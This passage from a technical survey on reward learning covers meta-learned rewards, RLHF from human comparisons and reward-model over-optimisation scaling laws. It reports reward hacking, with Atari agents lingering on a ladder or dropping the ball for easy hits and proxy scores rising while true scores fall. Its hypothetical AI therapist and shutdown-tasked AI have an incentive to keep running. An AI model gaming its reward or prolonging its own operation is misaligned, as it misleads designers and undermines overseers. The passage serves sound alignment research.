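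Singh and colleagues still think the textbook rule, that a reward should specify what the agent should achieve and never how, is good advice for rewards written by hand. Their own rewards break this rule and still work because an extensive search tested each candidate over whole agent lifetimes, which a designer working from intuition does not do.

### Differentiating through the agent's learning

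Testing thousands of reward functions one by one is practical only if each consists of a few numbers. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) use a neural network for the reward and improve it by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting its weights to raise the outside score.

In the inner loop, an agent starts a newly drawn task with a random policy. The reward network assigns a reward to each step, and policy gradient makes actions that led to high reward more likely. The agent never trains on the task's own reward. The outer loop adds up that reward over the agent's lifetime of many episodes to get a score. It then calculates how a small change in the network's weights would have altered the agent's updates, and therefore its later behaviour and score.

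For example, suppose an agent goes left with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), where θ starts at 0, and otherwise goes right. The task's reward is 1 for left and 0 for right, and the network's reward is η for left and 0 for right. On average, one policy-gradient update with a step size of 1 moves θ from 0 to 0.25η. The probability of going left stays at 0.5 if η = 0 and rises to 0.56 if η = 1. Its slope with respect to η is positive at η = 0 (0.0625), so the outer loop raises η. The outer loop adjusts η only according to its effect on the agent's next policy, not to match the task's reward.

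A real lifetime can contain thousands of updates, too many to differentiate through. Zheng and colleagues therefore follow the effect of the reward through only five updates at a time. A second network, the lifetime value function, estimates how much task reward the agent will collect in the rest of its life. The outer loop adds this estimate to the rewards it has observed:

G ≈ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV

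Here V is the estimate after n steps. An action that lowers the immediate reward can therefore count as a success if it yields information the agent will use many episodes later.

Both networks are recurrent and take in everything since the start of the lifetime: states, actions, task rewards and the ends of episodes. The reward for entering a room can therefore fall once the agent has searched it. The agent's policy takes only the present state as input, and it carries what it learns between episodes only through changes to its weights. Rewards that depend on this history avoid some of the limits that Abel and colleagues proved for Markovian rewards, but training the networks takes a lot of computation. With 64 lifetimes running in parallel and 200,000 updates to the reward network, each small grid requires about 64 million policy updates.

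### Four grid worlds

Zheng and colleagues compared training on the learned reward with training on the task's own reward, either for each episode or for the whole lifetime, and with adding a bonus for rarely visited states. They averaged the results over 30 runs.

| Environment | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | Find an invisible goal in one of four rooms. It stays in place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. | Agents learned faster than with the task's reward or the bonus. |
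| Random ABC | Choose among three objects whose values stay fixed for a lifetime of 50 episodes. | Agents came close to the best strategy the researchers could design by hand. |
| Key-Box | The same, but the objects are boxes and the agent must first fetch a key. A lifetime is 5,000 episodes. | Agents were again close to the best. With the task's reward they never learned to open a box. |
| Non-stationary ABC | The values of A and C, 1 and −1, swap every 250 episodes of a 1,000-episode lifetime. | Agents recovered from each swap faster than with the other rewards. |

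In Empty Rooms, the network rewarded visits to new places until the agent found the goal, and then rewarded only going back to it. The bonus for rare states and a standard curiosity reward both kept drawing agents away from the goal after they had found it. In Non-stationary ABC, the network began to penalise the agent's favourite choice a few episodes before each swap. This made the policy more random and easier to change.

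Random ABC shows why the score has to cover a whole lifetime. Object A is worth anything from −1 to 1, B from −0.5 to 0 and C from 0 to 0.5. An agent maximising its return in a single episode would choose C, which is worth 0.25 on average, compared with 0 for A. Trying A once, then C once, and keeping to the better of the two yields about 0.40 on average in each later episode. Over 50 episodes, this strategy earns about 19, compared with 12.5 for always choosing C (ignoring discounting). When Zheng and colleagues trained the network to maximise the return of single episodes, it did worse in every environment except Empty Rooms. Limiting the network's input to the present step hurt performance more generally, because its rewards could no longer depend on what the agent had already tried.

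Key-Box resembles the earlier example of the key and the locked exit. Picking up the key earns no reward, and the objects move in every episode, giving more than 3 billion possible states. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the network captured that the key is necessary. But there was always exactly one key, and every box was locked. A network that rewarded picking up a key as an end in itself would have done just as well, but it would mislead the agent in a room with spare keys or an open box. The experiment therefore shows that the network can encourage steps in the right order, but not that it represents the key as a means to opening the box.

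The comparisons in the table also give the learned reward an advantage, since the other agents had no experience of earlier lifetimes. Zheng and colleagues therefore added two methods that pass on such experience through a policy. RL², which trains a recurrent policy over many lifetimes, did better than the learned reward. Its agents could find their way around from the first episode, while an agent with a learned reward still has to learn how to walk to an object. The learned reward did better than MAML, which passes on a starting policy designed to adapt quickly.

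### Changed actions and other kinds of learner

The learned reward has an advantage over a copied policy when the agent changes. Every experiment above includes a retraining test, because each lifetime starts with a new agent. Zheng and colleagues made the test stricter in Random ABC by swapping the left and right actions, and the up and down actions. New agents still learned well from the old reward, because the network rewards changes of state, such as reaching object A, no matter which action causes them. The copied policies did poorly because they kept choosing the same actions as before the swap. The reward also worked for agents that could move diagonally, which no agent had done while the network was learning.

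A third test changed the learning algorithm. The network had learned its reward with actor-critic agents, which adjust their policies directly, but it also helped agents that used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and picks the highest. This is encouraging because Booth and colleagues had found that hand-written rewards that suited one algorithm often failed with another. However, the test used only one small environment and one pair of algorithms, and the objects kept the same range of values throughout.

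### A robot arm

*Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) moved from grids to a simulated robot arm. It treats the reward network as an agent whose actions are the rewards it gives. The network varies its rewards at random, and ordinary reinforcement learning makes those that lead to better lifetimes more likely. This avoids differentiating through the arm's learning, so the designer can use any learning algorithm in the inner loop. However, the training signal may be noisier, because the outer loop has to discover by trial and error what it could otherwise have computed from a gradient.

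Each new agent had only 4,000 steps, or eight attempts, to learn to reach a point, close a door or press a button. Agents trained on the learned reward succeeded much more often than those trained on the benchmark's hand-shaped reward. The outer loop had scored agents with that same hand-shaped reward, so the result supports Singh and colleagues' claim that training an agent on a score is not necessarily the best way to maximise that score.

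The learned reward worked equally well when the door or button was in a new position. Pappalardo and colleagues then trained a reward network on ten kinds of task and tested it on five others, such as opening a drawer and pulling a lever. The network still helped new agents improve, but they succeeded considerably less often than on the training tasks.

### Rewards for food and movement

Evolution has no outer loop that calculates a score. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, imitate this with a population of simulated animals. Eating adds energy and moving uses it up. An animal with plenty of energy is more likely to reproduce, and one with little is more likely to die. Each newborn has to learn its behaviour from scratch, but it inherits two reward weights from its parent, with small random changes:

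reward = w_food × food eaten + 0.01 × w_move × size of movement

The weights started close to zero. After 300 to 400 generations, the food weight was clearly positive in all five runs. The movement weight was slightly negative, which saves energy, in three runs and large and positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that enjoying movement helps newborns, who have to move around to discover that food is rewarding, but hinders adults who already know how to forage. When the food supply kept shifting from one corner to another, the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs.

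When the environment also contained poisonous food, the animals in most runs evolved a positive reward for eating it, even though it reduced their energy. The environment could hold three ordinary items for every poisonous one, so an animal that ate everything would still have gained energy overall. Selection apparently fixed the reward that mattered most, while the others drifted. An evolved reward is therefore an unreliable guide to what helps an animal survive, even in the environment where it evolved.

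### The score still needs a designer

In all these projects except this simulation, designers still face the specification problem when they choose the outside score. If that score were the points in CoastRunners, the outer loop would select whichever reward taught new boats to circle the lagoon soonest, and a stronger search would only exploit the bad score more thoroughly.

One benefit of moving the score to the outer loop is that it does not have to guide learning step by step. It can come late and measure performance over a whole lifetime, for example by counting finished races, while the reward network guides the agent along the way. Booth and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour. But learning in the outer loop also needs guidance. Pappalardo and colleagues used a hand-shaped reward there, and they name learning from rare success signals alone as a goal for future work.

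After training, the network also still depends on the score. Zheng and colleagues' network takes the task's reward as input at every step, and Pappalardo and colleagues' network takes a signal of success. Without this input, neither could detect that an agent had reached its goal, so a designer who cannot measure success while a new agent is learning cannot use these networks without changing them.

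Recent projects have language models write the reward as a program, which people can read. *R²E* (2026) has a model combine the two best-performing reward programs so far and alter the result. *EvoRS* (2026) revises the criteria, the scoring and the way of combining scores while the agent is training, but holds them fixed between revisions so that rewards remain comparable.

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, select reward programs without scoring them on any particular task. They train an agent on each program in a population, test every agent on every reward, and keep a reward if its own agent scores highest on it and beats random behaviour. One language model then decides what kinds of reward to try next, and another writes the code. The aim is to build up a stock of skills, so the method selects rewards that agents can learn from and that produce distinctive behaviour,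 whether or not anyone wants that behaviour. In a card-handling environment, a new policy trained for 10,000 episodes to choose among 15 of the finished agents did better on ten unseen tasks, which people had specified, than policies trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes.

### When conditions change

A reward that led agents to score well in one environment can lead them to score poorly on the same measure in a new one. If thirst no longer prevented eating in Singh and colleagues' grid, the penalty for thirst would still send agents to the water, and they would eat less. Similarly, the Random ABC network penalises visits to B, which was never worth more than 0 during training. If B became the best object, the penalty would steer new agents away from it, and the network might never receive the task reward showing that B had become valuable.

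In another of Singh and colleagues' experiments, the best reward encouraged a behavior long before it became useful. Two boxes stood in a grid, and they held no food for the first 10,000 steps of each agent's life. The reward still made opening boxes attractive, so agents spent this period running between the empty boxes. When food appeared, they were ready to eat it at once, while agents with a reward based only on fitness still had to learn that boxes mattered. If food had never appeared, the first group would have kept opening boxes without any benefit. Someone inferring these agents' goals from the first half of their lives could have identified the reward correctly without learning that its purpose was to help them get food later.

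The environment also changes when other agents learn. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) point out that evolution slowly aligns reward with fitness, but that a population evolving together keeps changing what counts as fit, so the reward has no fixed target. They instead propose a fixed, hand-specified reward for the survival and copying of an agent's genes, which they consider possible only in a simulation.

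The alternative is to keep adjusting the reward. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, argues that we can't expect to find a single correct measure of success in an open world, so rewards have to be judged by whether the creatures that have them survive. In his simulation, each creature inherits reward weights from its mother, along with an expectation of how much reward of each kind a creature should have collected by a given age. Offspring inherit a larger weight for an activity if their mother collected more reward from it than expected, and a smaller weight if she collected less.

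Bailey tested this with coins, which the creatures had learned to collect although they were useless. He raised the supply from 10 coins every ten seconds to as many as 150, enough for collecting to crowd out eating and reproduction. The updating rule alone could make this worse, because mothers who find more coins than expected pass on a stronger taste for them. But creatures that spend their time on coins rarely reproduce, so selection can work against the habit. The population did abandon the harmful behaviour and also responded appropriately to new items.

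Bailey still chose the initial weights and the list of things that could be rewarded, and he fixed the penalty for pain. Everything else could change in whatever way helped the population last. If the coins had been the designer's purpose, the same process would have removed that purpose from the reward network.

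## Game agents trained on rewards learned from human judgements

The outer loops just described needed a score to maximise. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind replaced the score with a person's judgements of which behaviour was better. They ran three processes side by side. In the first, an agent practised on rewards from a network. In the second, a program showed a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and the person picked the better clip, declared a tie or answered "can't tell". The third process kept refitting the network to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. As the agent improved, it produced new kinds of clip, and people's judgements of those clips changed the reward.

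Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, and people judged less than 1 per cent of what the agent did. The program usually trained three networks on different samples of the data and chose the pairs of clips for which their predictions differed most. On some tasks this worked less well than choosing pairs at random. To remove other clues to the goal, the researchers blacked out the score on the screen and no longer ended an episode when a robot fell over, because an early ending would have given the agent information about the task.

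### A backflip and fifteen hidden scores

The method was meant for tasks that have no score. In the best-known example, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do backflips, a task with no obvious way to write a reward. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, it could flip, land upright and repeat. A second robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in the racing game Enduro learned to stay level with the other cars from about 1,300. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, and the evidence for all three behaviours is video.

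Christiano and colleagues tested agents on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the true reward from them. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The games took 5,500 human comparisons each, and the results were more mixed. Synthetic comparisons, which a program generates from the hidden score, brought the agent to about the level of ordinary training in BeamRider and Pong, but never in Breakout or Space Invaders. With human comparisons, the Q\*bert agent failed to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result from human comparisons comes from a single run.

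In Enduro, the agent trained on human judgements beat one trained on the score with the same algorithm. An untrained agent rarely overtakes another car by chance, so the score gave it little to learn from, whereas people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Something similar may have happened with the robots, which did slightly better with 1,400 synthetic comparisons than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the network gave positive reward to whatever usually came before high reward. If so, its output included some of the value function. That would have made learning easier, but it becomes a problem if the agent can collect the reward for being about to succeed without ever succeeding.

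### At the top of the ladder

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons each. The agents first imitated a few recorded games by an expert player, which took them to places that an untrained agent would rarely reach. Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in the adventure games Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

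Agents trained on learned rewards exceeded human performance in Pong and Enduro. In other games they scored far below agents that had the same demonstrations and the true score, with 35,000 points against 106,000 in Hero and 500 against 12,400 in Seaquest. One reason is that a synthetic judge's answer depends only on which score is higher, not by how much, so it is the same for 10 points against 11 as for 10 against 100.

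Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward network from the most successful run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though having a good reward from the first step might have helped it learn faster. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the learned reward rose during training while the game score collapsed.

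In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe the agents' behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, the agent walked left and right under a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch him. Marklund and colleagues point out that the learned reward, displayed in a video of the ladder, is high while the agent climbs, and they interpret this as reward for a means. The Private Eye agent sometimes jumped and missed, which suggests that its network also rewarded near misses, and they count that as a separate fault.

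Human raters probably played no part in the reward for the ladder. The frozen networks came from the best of several runs, and each experiment with human raters had only one run, so the labels were almost certainly synthetic. Synthetic labels depend only on the total points in each clip, so they give no credit for progress toward later points. However, a clip lasts 25 steps, and the label doesn't show when in the clip the points came. Suppose every clip in which the agent takes the key also shows it at the top of the ladder. A network that gives the whole reward to the key fits these labels no better than one that gives half to the key and half to the ladder. Ibarz and colleagues found that the learned rewards generally matched the true ones well over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25, and that agents exploited the imprecise timing.

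A clip of an agent standing on the ladder without scoring would help to correct the error. If the network is still being trained, such clips appear as soon as the agent begins to linger there, and the next comparisons lower the ladder's reward, whereas a frozen network is not trained on them.

The runs with human raters went wrong in other ways. In Pong and Breakout, raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learned reward sometimes favoured dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. Raters also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, presumably to encourage it, but this created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless moves. Plain labelling errors, at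 a rate of 5 to 10 per cent, contributed to the problems in Montezuma's Revenge but made little difference in most other games.

### A small mixture with a large effect

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the general problem with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she only wants to be healthy. Her choice alone doesn't show which is true. They built an environment with three states to find out how much harm a wrong guess can do.

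| State | True reward | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | "Move" reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε, and otherwise the agent remains |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | "Move" leads to the terminal goal, and "stay" keeps the agent where it is |
| Terminal goal | M, a large number | The agent returns to the common state |

The designer wants the highest average reward per step over an unlimited time. If M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a round trip lasts 17 steps on average, 15 of them in the common state, and earns 20 − 1 = 19. That averages 19/17, or about 1.12, per step, which is the best any policy can do. The worst policy is to stay at the instrumental goal, which earns −1 per step.

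Without discounting, the sum of future rewards is infinite, so the value V of a state has to measure how far those rewards exceed the average reward of 1.12. If the common state has value 0, the terminal goal has value 18.88, because it gives a reward of 20, which is 18.88 above average, and then leads to the common state. The instrumental goal gives a reward of −1, which is 2.12 below average, and then leads to the terminal goal, so its value is 18.88 − 2.12 = 16.76. The instrumental goal is therefore almost as valuable as the terminal goal, even though its own reward is negative.

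A learned reward r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

where r is the true reward and β is above 0 and at most 1. Multiplying r̂ by a positive number or adding a constant makes no difference. In the example, increasing β has this effect:

| β | Learned reward per step for round trips | Learned reward per step for staying at the instrumental goal | True reward per step of the agent's choice |
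|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.12 | −1 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| 0.15 | 1.26 | 1.66 | −1 |
| 1 | 2.10 | 16.76 | −1 |

The mixture does no harm until β reaches about 0.126. Above that, the agent switches directly from the best possible policy to the worst, so a designer who tested a slightly lower β would have had no warning.

The tipping point is roughly 1/M + ε. With M = 200 and an average wait of 150 steps in the common state, a mixture of 1.2 per cent is enough. The tipping point gets close to zero only when the prize is large and the wait is long. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum degree of mixing, a large enough M and a small enough ε make the agent settle at the instrumental goal. Their proof uses an M above 9/β² and an ε below β/3, which is much stricter than this example requires.

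They think two features of the example are the ones that matter in general. Some states offer a high reward but the agent cannot visit them often, and other states have a high value and a low reward but the agent can visit them any number of times. Montezuma's Revenge seems to have both. By their account, finishing the level ends the game, so the agent can collect that reward only once, while it can stand on the ladder indefinitely. The theorem covers only the three-state example. They also say their definition is probably too exact for real networks, whose errors will not be a neat weighted average of reward and value.

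A reward can include value, but problems arise when the agent receives that value again at every step. Potential-based shaping with the value function as the potential instead rewards the agent for moving to a better state and penalizes it for moving to a worse one, so standing still at the instrumental goal brings no bonus. Marklund and colleagues cite a related 2024 result by Knox and colleagues, who showed that the best policies stay the same if the learned reward measures how much worse an action is than the best available one. The ideal potential in the corridor produced rewards of this kind. However, Knox and colleagues found that agents did poorly in several environments when the learned reward only approximated this measure.

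### Why people reward the means

People consider likely future outcomes when they choose. *SP3O* (2026), which describes a way of training agents on comparisons without a reward model, points out that when two clips contain equal reward, people usually prefer the one that ends nearer the goal. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same argument about language models, saying that people judge an unfinished attempt by imagining how it will continue, and that their preference can reverse if they expect it to continue badly.

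The standard formula explains each choice only by the rewards inside the clips. Marklund and colleagues analyze what the network learns when people also consider the value of the state in which a clip ends. If two clips start in the same state and last one step, the shared start cancels out, and the person's choice depends only on the difference in value between the two end states. The network can represent that choice only through rewards, so it learns the difference in value as a difference in reward. With unlimited data, and enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant.

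This is the case β = 1. In the three-state example with ε = 1/15, an agent trained on this reward settles at the instrumental goal whenever M is above about 1.08. A round trip is worthwhile only if M is above 1, so the agent fails in nearly every case where a goal is worth reaching.

Longer clips contain more reward, while the value of the last state still counts only once, so raters' judgements should depend more on reward and less on that value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe failures even with longer clips. A rater who sees an entire run has little left to anticipate, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare whole runs for this kind of reason. However, longer clips take up more of the raters' time. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame, and they chose the shortest clips that people could take in quickly.

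Another remedy is to tell raters to judge only what they can see in the clip, not what they expect to happen next. Both Atari projects did this, but the second still produced agents that prioritized hitting the ball over scoring. The instructions may be partly responsible. The 2017 guide for Breakout listed hitting the ball along with breaking the blocks, and raters for one robot had instructions to put standing upright before moving forwards. That advice improved the robot's training, so a designer can have good reasons to ask raters to reward behaviour that is only a means to the goal.

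Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment begins by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute and builds up from there. A reward function learned from choices between transcripts of professional therapy might reward each short success. A cured patient stops coming, which ends the rewards, so the best policy under this function would be to repeat the one-minute exercise forever. A provider would presumably notice and fix this, but the system might then repeat some other intermediate step. The same reasoning applies to an AI whose task is to shut itself down. If it earns reward for steps towards shutdown, it has an incentive to keep running so that it can take more of them.

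### More retraining experiments

The Atari paper covers freezing a reward and retraining on it in about half a page, while McKinney and colleagues made it the subject of their work. For the running robot described earlier, they ran reward learning ten times at each training budget for the original agent, with 2,000 comparisons per run, and trained five new agents on each finished reward. Each budget produced 50 new agents, whose average true return fell as the budget rose. Their paper does not report an overall failure rate.

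McKinney and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times in a 20-by-20 grid with an inner and an outer room. When a single network supplied the reward, some of the new agents did much better than the originals, and almost as many did much worse. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its original. In a third environment, a 10-by-10 grid with a reward in one corner, training the original agent for longer did not make the new agents perform worse, although the learned reward moved further from the true one after 400,000 steps, as measured by EPIC. McKinney and colleagues suggest that performance is unlikely to decline gradually in such a small task because an agent either finds the best policy or fails completely.

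These experiments seem to show two kinds of failure. If the explanation for the running robot is right, its reward was informative about good running but gave little guidance to an agent that could not yet run, so the new agents might have learned to run with a better learning algorithm. In Montezuma's Revenge, the new agent was very good at collecting the learned reward, and a better algorithm would only have brought it to the ladder sooner. Plotting the learned reward next to the true one, as Ibarz and colleagues did, helps distinguish these failures, but only when the true reward is known.

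### Does a reward that keeps changing need to pass?

Christiano and colleagues had already tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any, and its rallies went on endlessly. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. Ibarz and colleagues agreed. With continual updates, the score sometimes dropped temporarily as the learned reward rose, especially when labels were noisy. They found lasting reward hacking only when the reward network was frozen.

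A defender of the method can therefore reply that the retraining test requires something the network was never meant to provide. The network has to score only what the current agent does and might do next, and it no longer needs to score a beginner's mistakes correctly. The 2017 Atari experiments fit this description, since the program kept only the latest 3,000 comparisons. McKinney and colleagues agree that someone who needs only a passable policy for the exact training environment can keep the agent and discard the reward. But they argue that this is learning a policy from preferences, with the reward network as a training aid, and should not be called learning a reward function.

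Among the advantages of a separate reward, according to Leike and colleagues, are that a designer who understands it knows what the agent is trying to achieve, can tell whether a fault lies in the reward or in the agent, and can later replace the agent with a more capable one. A reward that fails the retraining test provides much less of this, because the original agent's good behaviour depends on the whole series of rewards and corrections it received, which the final network only partly records. A new agent also needs new feedback. This was affordable for an Atari game in 2017, at about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. It would cost far more if the raters had to be doctors or engineers.

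Continual feedback also corrects a loophole only after the agent has begun to use it. The delay does no damage in a video game, but Leike and colleagues point out that some real-world outcomes are too harmful to allow even once.

Updating can fix errors caused by missing data, but it may not fix errors in how the formula interprets people's choices. If raters favor an agent at the top of the ladder because they expect it to fetch the key, further comparisons will keep the ladder's reward high. The error persists until raters notice that the agent never goes on to the key and stop giving it credit for what they expected it to do next.

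## Language models trained against a learned reward model

Chatbot developers adopted the method from the Atari experiments, with a language model as the agent and written responses in place of video clips. Unlike an Atari game, a conversation has no score to compare the learned reward with, so if a reward model overrates a certain kind of answer, somebody has to notice it by reading the responses.

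A reward model for text is itself a language model with a different output. An ordinary language model gives a probability for each possible next word. The developer swaps this for an output of one number, then trains the network on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen by a judge and one rejected. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the usual training loss, which comes from the Bradley-Terry formula:

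loss = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if they score the same, and 2.13 if the chosen one scores 2 points lower.

A developer can use the finished reward model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the program keeps the one with the highest score, without further training. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO makes high-scoring responses more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also includes a frozen copy of the starting model in this loop, which is used to penalize the language model for diverging from it.

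### Measuring drift

The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving response y, and π(y) the trained model's. Then

KL = the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's responses

Suppose the starting model answers a question with A or B equally often, and the trained model answers A 90 per cent of the time. The KL divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be 0 if nothing had changed and 0.69 if the trained model always answered A.

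During training, the reward for each response y is its score minus λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π is the model being trained, π₀ is the starting model, and the designer chooses λ. The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(score/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If responses A and B start out equally likely and A scores 1 point more, a λ of 0.5 makes A e², or about 7.4, times as likely as B. Halving λ makes A about 55 times as likely. A response that the starting model would almost never write needs a very high score to become common.

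Best-of-n sampling also moves the output away from the starting model by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.84 for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000.

### A true score that rises and then falls

Measuring over-optimisation requires a true score for every response, and human judgements are too expensive to collect on that scale. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and optimised a language model against each proxy.

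The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence and the starting model's score set to 0, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly it is lost, and both depend on the method and the reward model. Take best-of-n with the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2:

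| Candidates (n) | KL | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at α²/(4β) = 1.25 when d = α/(2β) = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25. With these values, going past the peak does little harm, because it would take about 200 billion candidates to bring the score back to 0. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since each update starts from the last one. Its curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72 and returns to 0 at d = 7.39.

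The best-of-n formula passed a real test. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. (The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.)

Larger reward models had a smaller β and a higher peak. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not make up for having too few. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less from the training, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's.

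In this experiment, the drift penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. With the penalty, training stopped at a smaller KL divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence was no better than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

Direct alignment algorithms, which train the language model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these algorithms' results, with GPT-4's judgements as the true score. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

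### Why the true score falls

Random error in the reward model cannot by itself explain the fall in the true score. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. Picking the highest proxy score then selects equally for quality and for luck, so the true score still rises, on average by half as much as the proxy score.

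Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in that data, so the reward model learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data, even though the extra length no longer helps. The barely explored room in McKinney and colleagues' grid had the same effect on new agents.

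One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy's highest-scoring answer among 10 candidates was "A sponge". Among 100, it was a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model scored much lower. Among 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. That last score illustrates that the gold model is only a stand-in for what people want. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from its labels, but it doesn't measure any gap between those labels and what people want.

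### How much optimisation the data can support

A designer would like to know how far to optimise with a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an answer from a simple picture. Each possible response has a hidden true reward, drawn from a bell curve with spread σ. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses and reveals nothing about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best response covered. In the version most favourable to the designer, where every response could answer every prompt, the gain is therefore at most

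σ√(2 log(1 + 2M))

The ceiling is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by little more than a third. Drift also limits the gain, since a policy with a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K). The smaller limit applies, so K should grow roughly as fast as log M, or by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in data.

They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. When the labels had no noise, the peak true score followed √(log M) closely, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99. The data rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but for the smallest proxy log M fits almost as well as √(log M), with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992. The experiment selected or reweighted responses that a fixed language model had already written, rather than training the model.

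The theory assumes that the designer picks all the pairs in advance. Collecting new comparisons during training, as in the Atari work, may do better. Gao and colleagues calculate the possible benefit by assuming that each new reward model starts a new curve with the same α and β. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, going to d = 4 with one reward model gives 1.23, while four rounds of d = 1 give 1 each, for a total of 4. This assumption is probably too optimistic. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work in which repeated retraining slowed over-optimisation, but each further round helped less.

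### Could a proxy be impossible to hack?

These curves concern particular reward models. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked more generally what it would take to rule out the problem completely. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. If no such pair exists, raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return.

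Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom seems safe even though it leaves out the kitchen, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but has a lower true reward.

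That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Compare two policies:

| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic and the kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Clean the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.6, otherwise nothing | 1.2 | 1.2 |

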